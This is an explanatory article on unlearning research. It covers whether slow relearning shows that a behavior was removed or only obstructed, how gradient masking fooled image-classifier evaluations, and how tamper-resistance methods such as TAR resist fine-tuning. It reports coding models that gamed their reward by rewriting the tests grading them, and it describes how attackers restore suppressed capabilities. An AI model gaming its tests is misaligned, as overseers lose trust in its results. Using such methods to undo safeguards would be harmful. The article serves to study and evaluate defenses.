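# Training methods that slow relearning without erasing the underlying behavior

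## How relearning can be slowed without removing anything

Relearning happens when further training brings back a behavior that developers had trained out of a machine-learning model. Researchers who work on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge or habits, use the speed of relearning to test how deep a correction went. If the behavior returns within a handful of training steps, the correction probably only hid it, while a slow return means the correction may have gone deeper. Some of these researchers now build training methods meant to slow relearning. But training can be slow for reasons unrelated to what a model has lost.

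*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that learned to cheat on their reward, the score that training pushes them to raise. During training on programming problems, the models had write access to their environment and could score by rewriting the tests that graded them. Suppose the developers notice the cheating and train the model on honest solutions until it stops. To find out whether the cheat is gone or only suppressed, they train a copy of the corrected model on examples of the cheat and measure how fast the cheating returns.

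He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran a close version of this test, using planted hints as a harmless stand-in for a hackable reward. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow hints on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The model then switched to the planted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint. Ordinary correction, which trains the model further on honest answers to hinted questions, cut this exploit rate to 5.9%, but retraining on 2,000 cheating examples raised it to 35.5%. The researchers also tested their own correction method, PEARL, which makes the model practice recovering from half-finished cheating answers. With PEARL, the exploit rate was 2.0% after correction and 21.8% after the same retraining.

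The PEARL model relearned the cheating more slowly, although on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the order reversed at 2,000 examples. Slower relearning may be enough for a developer who only wants the cheating not to return, but the result doesn't explain why relearning was slower.

### Suppression, removal and obstruction

A correction achieves *suppression* when the behavior no longer shows but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still contain what produces it. *Removal* means that this is gone from the weights, so the model would have to learn the behavior again from scratch. If the behavior returns quickly, that suggests suppression, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach a new skill but may well be enough to undo a shallow correction.

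In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked this reasoning on models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. In some copies, Kaleem then froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the cities of 48 of these people, so the facts had to remain in the lower layers. Other copies never learned those 48 facts. Both kinds of copy failed about equally often when asked for the cities. Kaleem then retrained each copy on half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not link the people in the test half to their cities, so any gain on that half beyond what retraining on unrelated people produced had to come from something already in the weights.

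The copies with hidden facts gained more than the never-taught copies. On a scale where 0.5 means that the two kinds of model are indistinguishable and 1 means perfect separation, the relearning test scored between 0.65 and 0.80. This is evidence that the test can tell them apart, though not strong evidence at the lower end. Without never-taught copies to compare with, a quick return would mean little, because some behaviors are easy to learn. Following a hint may be one of them, since GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before He and colleagues taught it anything.

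Slow relearning is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The original training may have removed the behavior, or it may have caused *obstruction*, which makes further training slow or unstable without removing the behavior. An obstructed model still has the behavior, or has weights very close to ones that produce it, but the usual training method makes poor progress toward bringing it back.

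### How training moves the weights

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the training data call for. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. To lower the loss, one moves each weight a little against its gradient:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

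The *learning rate* scales each update, and the *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain gradient descent applies the formula above directly, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies it to a gradient computed on a small random batch of the data. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Sophia also uses an estimate of curvature, which is explained below.

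*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, as in the developers' test on their corrected coding model. It can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them.

*Curvature* is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the slope may change a lot over a short distance, so long steps are risky. Curvature usually differs between directions, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes it in every direction. The *condition number* is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. When it is high, steps need to be tiny in some directions and large in others, but plain gradient descent has only one learning rate for all of them.

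### A loss with two weights

Let a model have only two weights, x and y, and let the loss be

L(x, y) = (1000x² + y²) / 2

The loss is lowest at (0, 0), which represents the weights at which the old behavior is back. The corrected model starts at (1, 1). The gradient is (1000x, y), so the curvature is 1000 along x and 1 along y, and the condition number is 1000.

With a learning rate of 1/1000 and an initial gradient of (1000, 1), the first update subtracts 1 from x and 0.001 from y, which moves the model to (0, 0.999). So x reaches its target in one step, but y is only multiplied by 0.999 at each step. Reducing y a thousandfold takes n steps, where 0.999ⁿ = 0.001, so n ≈ 6,900.

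A higher learning rate helps only a little. If the rate is above 2/1000, each step moves x past zero to a point farther away than where it started, so the run diverges. The best fixed rate is just under that limit, and training with it still takes about 3,450 steps.

Newton's method divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction. Here the step is 1000/1000 = 1 along x and 1/1 = 1 along y, so the model goes from (1, 1) to (0, 0) in one update.

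The distance to the solution is about 1.41 in both runs. Now replace the factor 1000 by 1. The start and the solution stay where they were, and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 also arrives in one step. Someone who stretches the loss along x, then, can turn a one-step recovery into one of thousands of steps without moving the model any further from the old behavior. That is obstruction in its simplest form. (Real networks have billions of weights and loss surfaces that are not neat bowls, so Newton's method isn't a practical option there. Sophia and similar optimizers approximate it.)

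The example also shows a limit of obstruction. The loss falls from 500.5 to below 0.5 in the first step. If the old behavior depended mainly on x, it would return at once, and the slow change in y would not prevent that. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number does not guarantee slow training in general, because the loss can still fall fast wherever the gradient is large.

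A model's total excess error over the whole course of retraining can't by itself show whether the model has lost something or is only harder to train. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes this total as a measure of how much of the forgotten data a model still holds, and treats a large total as a sign that the data's influence is gone. But the upper limit the paper derives for the total, under gradient descent, is the product of the model's current error on the forgotten data and the condition number. The total can therefore grow with the condition number, which went from 1 to 1000 in the two-weight example while the distance stayed fixed.

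### Other ways to slow descent

High curvature is one of several ways to slow relearning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) review the options in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and are skeptical of most of them.

- **Bad local minima.** A developer could place the model in a dip of the loss surface from which gradient descent does not escape, but such dips are rare in large networks, hard to find on purpose, and escapable with some added noise.
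- **Greater distance.** A developer could move the weights further from any setting that produces the behavior, though a pretrained model tends to lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods that push for distance have worked poorly.
- **High curvature.** Steep curvature in some directions forces a small learning rate, and progress in all the other directions then slows down, as it did for y above.
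- **Flat regions.** Where the loss barely slopes, the gradient is close to zero and each update changes almost nothing.
- **Noisy gradients.** If the gradient varies wildly from one estimate to the next, the updates partly cancel out, a trick that failed in image classifiers, where it was one form of gradient masking (depriving an attacker of useful gradients while the weakness remains).

Rosati and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the loss landscape would help, since low curvature lets whoever is retraining the model use a higher learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues, however, build a defense partly on flatness and argue that it closes the gap left by curvature alone. Both can be right, depending on whether the person retraining the model thinks to raise the learning rate.

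Greater distance is the only one of the five that could be a sign of removal, since a model that had really lost a behavior would presumably have to move some distance to regain it. The other four give no evidence about whether the behavior is still there.

### What relearning time depends on

*Relearning time* is the number of training steps until a score for the behavior reaches a chosen threshold. For the cheating model, it could be the number of steps until the model cheats on half of the test problems. Most published measurements, however, concern hazardous knowledge, and many use a benchmark called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

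*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test whose published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge because its questions cover material that leads up to, borders on or forms part of that knowledge, but omit the most sensitive details. The open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method and 29.3% afterwards. They regard a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, since it can know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them.

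A low score can partly reflect the test format. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. Without any retraining, it scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in its usual chat format and read the answers from its free text.

The WMDP results below concern how long models take to relearn knowledge. Applying them to reward hacking is an extrapolation, because the weights may encode a habit of rewriting tests quite differently from a fact about a virus.

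The learning rate strongly affects how many steps relearning takes. Rosati and colleagues retrained several unlearned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps until each reached 60% on the biology questions. At the lowest learning rate, the version treated with an unlearning method called ELM took 120 steps. The version treated with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a random direction, had not reached 60% when the run ended at 510 steps. At a rate thirty times higher, ELM took 20 steps and RMU took 23. Someone who tested only the lowest rate would have concluded that RMU removed the knowledge much more thoroughly than ELM.

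Relearning time also depends on the optimizer. With the ELM version and one fixed learning rate, Rosati and colleagues needed 26 steps using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 60 on average using Sophia. With Muon, another recent optimizer, the model was still far short of the 60% threshold after 765 steps. Some of this difference is an artifact, because the same learning rate produces updates of different sizes in different optimizers, and Muon did reach the threshold at a higher rate. A relearning time is therefore close to meaningless unless the optimizer and learning rate are reported with it.

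*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless text for retraining models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. In one case, text on the same topic as the forgotten facts brought back nothing even after many steps, while text with similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords in a few updates.

Retraining results also depend partly on the random seed, which sets, among other things, the order in which a run goes through its data. Qi and colleagues repeated three published retraining tests on a model built to resist tampering, using the original code and five seeds per test. The published results, two of them complete failures to restore the knowledge, fell within the range of the new runs. But in each test the best run scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added. Results also changed when they switched to a standard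 training library, and when they used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

Relearning time depends on the model, optimizer, learning rate, dataset, seed and threshold for counting the behavior as relearned, whereas a claim of removal is only about the weights. If the weights no longer hold a behavior, the model should not relearn it much faster than a model that never had it would learn it under the same settings, whatever those settings are. A single slow run is therefore weak evidence of removal, but a single run that is much faster than a suitable comparison model's can refute it.

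### Accidental and deliberate retraining

The value of slowing relearning depends on who retrains the model. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own documents isn't trying to restore the old behavior, though it could do so by accident. It will probably use common settings, run the job once and stop when its own task works. He et al. imitated this kind of accident by training their corrected models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. This training raised the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 5.9% to 11.1% when the model had received ordinary correction, and from 2.0% to 4.1% when it had been corrected with PEARL. A safeguard that only slows relearning may be enough to protect against such accidents, whether or not the behavior is still in the weights.

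A determined adversary who holds the weights can try other optimizers, learning rates and datasets, repeat a failed run with a new seed, or alter the model's structure before training it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish ordinary retraining (a "safety regime") from this kind of attack (a "security regime"). They report that their own defense, which raises curvature, stops ordinary retraining but fails against an attacker who understands it and accepts a larger model. Qi and colleagues draw a similar line between average-case and worst-case protection, and compare it with the rating of safes. A TL-15 certificate means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim of tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive deliberate changes to the weights, could likewise specify the tools and the time.

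The developers with the corrected coding model only want to know whether the cheat is gone. They face no adversary, but they still have to search as hard as an attacker would for training settings that bring it back. If the cheat does not return under their default settings but returns in twenty steps under another optimizer, it was still in the weights.

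## Gradient masking in image classifiers

In the 2010s, researchers defending image classifiers tested their models with standard attacks and concluded that the models were secure when those attacks failed. Stronger attacks often showed that the models were still vulnerable and that the defenses had only disrupted the gradients that the standard attacks follow.

### How attackers use gradients

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that a hardly visible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. The same change can also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. The attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most a set limit, ε.

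Random changes of that size rarely work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.03.

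So the attacker needs to know which way to move each pixel, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image contains exactly that:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

With this one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The most common of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), also moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. This is much like training, except that PGD changes the image instead of the weights and increases the loss.

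### How a defense can break the gradient

A robust classifier has few adversarial examples within the permitted limit on input changes. A defense can instead leave those examples in place but deprive the attacker of a useful gradient, which *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) calls *gradient masking*. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the loss under the worst permitted change minus the loss the attack achieves. The worst-case loss usually can't be computed, but subtracting the attack's loss from that of any stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity.

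Defensive distillation, an early example, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner reached 100% with new attacks. The defense had enlarged the scores that the network's last function, the softmax, turns into probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made a standard attack work again by scaling those scores back down and making two other small changes to the attack.

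Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data whose gradients were exactly zero. The trained models were often completely confident in their answers, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded their tiny gradients to zero.

Training can produce masking too. Adversarial training, a common defense, trains the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied models trained only against one-step attacks. The loss surfaces of these models curved sharply around each image, so a single gradient was a poor guide to where the loss was high. The training objective was a low loss on the attack's output, which a model can achieve by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues relate this to reward hacking.

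*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports that one model trained this way correctly classified 71% of ordinary test images and 77% of images altered by the one-step attack, but 0% of images altered by PGD with the same limit.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examine defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable. They call the result *obfuscated gradients* and distinguish three kinds.

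*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step function. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image.

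*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that add randomness. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its designers' strongest attack, but fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues accounted for all the random transformations.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defense puts the image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is then a product of many factors, and it can become extremely small or extremely large. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, and its accuracy on adversarial images fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

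The new attacks replaced the broken gradient with a usable approximation. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its output, but uses a smooth substitute for the part that breaks the gradient when computing the gradient. If a cleaning step returns almost the same image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. The approximation can be fairly rough, because the attack takes many steps and the attacker checks the final image against the real defense.

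Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The designers of each defense had argued, without a mathematical proof, that it was robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had reported.

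### The checklist and its failure

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradient beat attacks that do, although the second group has strictly more information to work with.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, since the attacker could turn every image plain gray.
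- Random sampling around an image turns up adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy when its designers attacked it directly, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model.

The signs are good evidence that an attack is underperforming, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is strong. Although Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs might not cover every case, other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defense could pass.

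In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that a published defense, Parametric Noise Injection, was a counterexample to the checklist. The defense adds random noise inside the network, and its designers had found none of the five signs. On a set of 100 image classes, a network with the noise kept 60.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.9% for the same network without it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The checklist can still be useful, but a defense that passes it may still be masking gradients.

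Recent papers still rely on partial checks to argue against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites the weakness of attacks transferred from other models as evidence against masking, but leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work. *DRIFT* (2025) tries to rule out obfuscation by comparing the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss over very small steps. That check can catch a wrong gradient, but it would probably miss the problem in models trained against one-step attacks, where the gradient was correct at the image itself and misleading a little farther out.

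Attacking one's own defense more thoroughly helps, but it has not been enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, although almost all had already faced attacks adapted to them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### The pattern recurs in 2024

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" seemed to be an exception to gradient masking. This defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. When its designers started from a blank image and followed the gradient toward "cat", cat-like features appeared, as often happens with robust models.

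Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. They also checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. For this they retrained the model's last layer so that every image had a misclassified neighbor by construction. The attack passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defense meant little. (Kaleem's relearning test has the same merit, since it uses models known to contain the hidden facts.)

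Zhang and colleagues then built their attack from known techniques, averaging over the randomness and preparing the adversarial images on a version of the model without CrossMax. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and from 48% to 14% on the 100-class version.

Defenses do sometimes withstand attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, did well only against attacks that used its own gradients. Another kept most of its accuracy under every kind of attack. The attack using its true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected without masking, but even this defense showed signs of masking when attacks were allowed to make large changes to the image.

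The same mistake has turned up outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concerns defenses meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing a model's training images. Some of these defenses change the gradients that the attack depends on, but their designers keep testing them with fixed attacks and settings.

### From inputs to weights

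Relearning follows gradients with respect to the weights, while gradient-based attacks on image classifiers follow gradients with respect to the image. Masking the image gradient can leave the weight gradients intact. Thermometer encoding, for example, is applied before all the trainable weights, so the network trains normally even though the attacker's gradient with respect to the image is zero.

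The reverse is possible as well. Take a model with one weight, whose output is w × x. Its gradient with respect to the input x is w. Now write w as v/1000 and train v instead. Every output stays the same, and so does the input gradient. But the gradient for v is 1000 times smaller than it was for w, and each change in v has a thousandth of the effect on w. At the same learning rate, plain gradient descent now moves w a million times more slowly. Someone defending weights can therefore obstruct training without changing anything the model does, an option that someone masking input gradients doesn't have. (Here, a learning rate a million times higher undoes the trick.)

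Some lessons seem to carry over. Rosati and colleagues rely on the results on images when they dismiss noisy weight gradients as a defense. Their inference from input gradients to weight gradients is plausible because ordinary training already averages over many examples. Researchers can test defended language models for such noise, and they have found exploding gradients in TAR, a method for making these models tamper-resistant. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a parallel to the second warning sign: gradient-free attacks succeeded 16–97% of the time against safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with below 10% under the safeguards alone.

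Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. But someone with access to a model's weights can teach it almost anything given enough data and computing power, so making this harder may be the most that tamper resistance can offer.

An adversarial example is also much easier to verify than a recovered capability. Anyone can check that the change to the image is within the limit and that the model misclassifies the result. This check was needed for the first version of the 2024 re-evaluation, because a bug allowed changes ten times too large. One of the defense's designers found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and tested them with a separate program.

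When a capability returns after fine-tuning, the model may have learned it anew from the training data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The model predated the questions, so it had nothing to recover. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about other invented authors, apparently because the questions shared patterns that gave away some of the answers. In a test of unlearning, the same gain could have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

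Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, address this by retraining on one group of forgotten facts and testing on another, as Kaleem later did. For knowledge from the model's original training, the retrained unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model retrained the same way. This is about as close as relearning research comes to exhibiting an adversarial example, but it depends on the two groups of facts being independent.

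The analogy fails most clearly in what success guarantees. If a classifier has no adversarial examples within the limit, every attack within it must fail, but removing a behavior from a model does not guarantee that relearning will be slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which two measures of retained information are both zero and the model still recovers in one gradient step. A model can therefore relearn quickly even after real removal if the task is easy enough to learn from its current weights.

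Reward hacking is probably harder to test than factual knowledge, although this extrapolates from experiments on facts. Deeb and Roger could split their data into two groups because knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another. Rewriting the tests that grade a program, a form of reward hacking, is closer to a single habit, so examples of it on some problems might teach any coding model to do it on the rest. Splitting the problems would therefore not show whether the corrected model had recovered the old behavior or learned it again. To find out, the developers would need to give the same examples to a comparable model that had never cheated.

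## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Several tamper-resistance methods for language models use *adversarial meta-learning*. Developers simulate someone fine-tuning the model and adjust the weights until the simulated fine-tuning fails. This is similar to adversarial training, which defends an image classifier by attacking it during training.

### The inner and outer loops

Ordinary meta-learning makes models easier to fine-tune. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the standard example, searches for starting weights from which a few training steps give good results on any of several tasks. The adversarial version searches for starting weights from which training on an unwanted task goes badly. Each round has four steps:

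1. Copy the model's current weights.
2. Train the copy for a set number of steps on examples of the unwanted task, as an attacker would. This is the *inner loop*.
3. Measure how well the copy now does the task.
4. Discard the copy and change the original weights slightly, so that the same training would have ended worse for the attacker. This is the *outer loop*.

On its own, this procedure could simply wreck the model, since a ruined model is hard to teach anything. Developers therefore add a second term to the loss, which penalizes any decline in the abilities they want to keep. For the coding model that rewrote its tests, the inner loop would train copies to rewrite tests, and the ability to keep would be honest programming. (That application is hypothetical. The experiments below concern text classification, hazardous knowledge and harmful requests.)

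The outer loop measures only whether the attacker fails. The attacker may fail because the weights no longer hold the behavior or because the simulated optimizer can't make progress from its starting point, and nothing in the four steps favors removing the behavior over blocking the optimizer. Tramèr and colleagues found the same ambiguity in image classifiers. Training against one-step attacks had weakened those attacks without making the classifiers robust.

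### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). Their goal was a pretrained model that would give an attacker no head start on a harmful task. They measure the head start as

improvement = best score from the pretrained model − best score from an untrained model

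Both models get the same number of training examples and the same search over training settings. If the improvement, averaged over datasets of different sizes, is zero or less, the attacker does no better on average than by starting from random weights. Henderson and colleagues also define a version based on the amount of computation, but leave measuring it to later work.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The aim was to block the task of identifying each person's gender while preserving the model's ability to identify their profession. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, even an untrained model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so a pretrained model would have had almost no head start for MLAC to remove.

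MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker. The outer loop tunes the attacker's learning rate and final layer in the attacker's favor, and the rest of the model against the attacker. When there are only two classes, a model that always gives the wrong gender has a very high loss, yet anyone can recover the right answers by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the attacker's outputs before computing the loss, so that reversed answers don't count as a successful defense.

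The defense needed only 16 simulated steps, but attackers in the test could train for up to 1,000. Each attacker tried 50 combinations of settings, and the researchers repeated the search six times with different seeds and data. They even let the attackers choose settings by their scores on the evaluation set. At every dataset size, the blocked model did about as badly as an untrained one on the blocked task, but it could still classify professions. A similar method without the inner loop of simulated fine-tuning had no apparent effect once the attackers fine-tuned the model, so that loop probably made the difference.

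This is a good result against a fairly thorough search, but it's unclear whether MLAC removed the information about gender or only obstructed relearning. Henderson and colleagues describe MLAC as an attempt to eliminate useful information about the harmful task from the weights. However, they also describe the blocked model as starting near a poor local optimum or a saddle point (where the loss is flat but not at a minimum), which would be obstruction, and they note that an attacker might get out by resetting parts of the network.

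Comparing a blocked model with an untrained one can't show whether the ability to infer gender was removed. A pretrained model that had never been trained to infer gender would still have learned a good deal of English, so it would probably need fewer examples to learn the task than a model with random weights. If a blocked model learns the task as slowly as an untrained one, it has either lost more than the ability to do that task or become harder to train.

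### Scaling the idea to a large language model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied adversarial meta-learning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), needs a *forget set*, the data whose effect the developers want the model to unlearn, and a *retain set*, the data on which they want it to keep performing well.

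TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or part of a word) in the forget set and trains the model to align its internal activations with that vector. The model also keeps training on the retain set. Random Mapping alone reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to 59.4% on average.

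The second phase adds the inner and outer loops. If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimizes

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The first term, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on. The second term, the retain loss, combines the usual loss for predicting text in the retain set with the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the second phase began. The two λ factors weight these terms, and Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention.

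The second phase ran for 750 outer steps. For biosecurity, the researchers simulated six attacks, which combined three sources of training data with two learning rates. Each attack fine-tuned all the weights for 64 steps with AdamW. To reduce computation, the researchers calculated the tamper-resistance loss at many points along each run, since the weights after 20 steps, for example, are also the result of a 20-step attack.

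### The gradient of an attack

To improve the starting weights, the outer loop uses the gradient of the post-attack loss with respect to those weights. Computing this gradient exactly requires differentiating through all 64 updates, which involves second derivatives of the loss. This takes too much computation for a model with eight billion weights.

TAR uses a first-order approximation. It writes the attacked weights as

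attack(θ) = θ + change

and treats the change as a constant, although it really depends on θ. The gradient is then easy to get. The method computes it at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if moving the start would shift the whole training run by the same amount.

A model with one weight shows how far off the approximation can be. Suppose the attacker's loss is θ²/2 and the attack is one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. The step takes θ to 0.5θ, where the loss is 0.125θ². The exact gradient of that loss with respect to the starting weight is 0.25θ, while the approximation gives 0.5θ. The approximate gradient is twice as large but has the right sign, so the outer loop still moves the weight in the right direction.

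Raising the learning rate to 1.5 makes the step overshoot zero and end at −0.5θ, where the loss is again 0.125θ². The exact gradient is still 0.25θ, but the approximation now gives −0.5θ, so the outer loop would move the weight in a direction that helps the attacker. The curvature in this example is 1, and the sign is wrong whenever the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 1. The approximation worked well enough for TAR to resist many attacks, but a low tamper-resistance loss doesn't show how TAR achieved it.

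### Why maximizing entropy worked better

The attacker in the inner loop lowers the model's *cross-entropy* on hazardous text, a loss that is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. MLAC counters this by maximizing the same loss in the outer loop. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this and found that the loss exploded during the attacker's first few steps but stayed low later on, so the defense delayed the attacker by only a few steps.

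Using *entropy* as the target worked better. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all possible tokens. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76, reached when every token is equally likely. With this target, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress in any of the 64 steps.

Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very high value at one point in the attack can outweigh low values everywhere else. But that can't be the whole reason, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped cross-entropy in this comparison. A model can also reach a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, like the classifier that always gives the wrong gender, and a few steps may be enough to correct it. A model with high entropy after the attack has no confident predictions, and its cross-entropy on ordinary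 text can't be low. Tamirisa and colleagues describe their aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, instead of only raising its starting point.

The flattening seemed to last in a longer test, in which an attacker trained a TAR model for 1,000 steps, over fifteen times the length of the simulated attacks. The loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. Under the same attack, the loss of a model treated with LLMU, another unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the range where knowledge usually returns. Simulated attacks of 8, 16 or 32 steps tended to produce shorter and lower plateaus than attacks of 64 steps.

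### The reported results

In the revised version of their results, Tamirisa and colleagues report 26 attacks on biosecurity knowledge, each with 500 training steps and three random seeds. After these attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The safeguard also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

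After attack, the averages were 27.1% for chemistry and 28.6% for cybersecurity. These are closer to guessing, but the undefended model had scored only 47.8% and 46.4%, so there was less knowledge to suppress.

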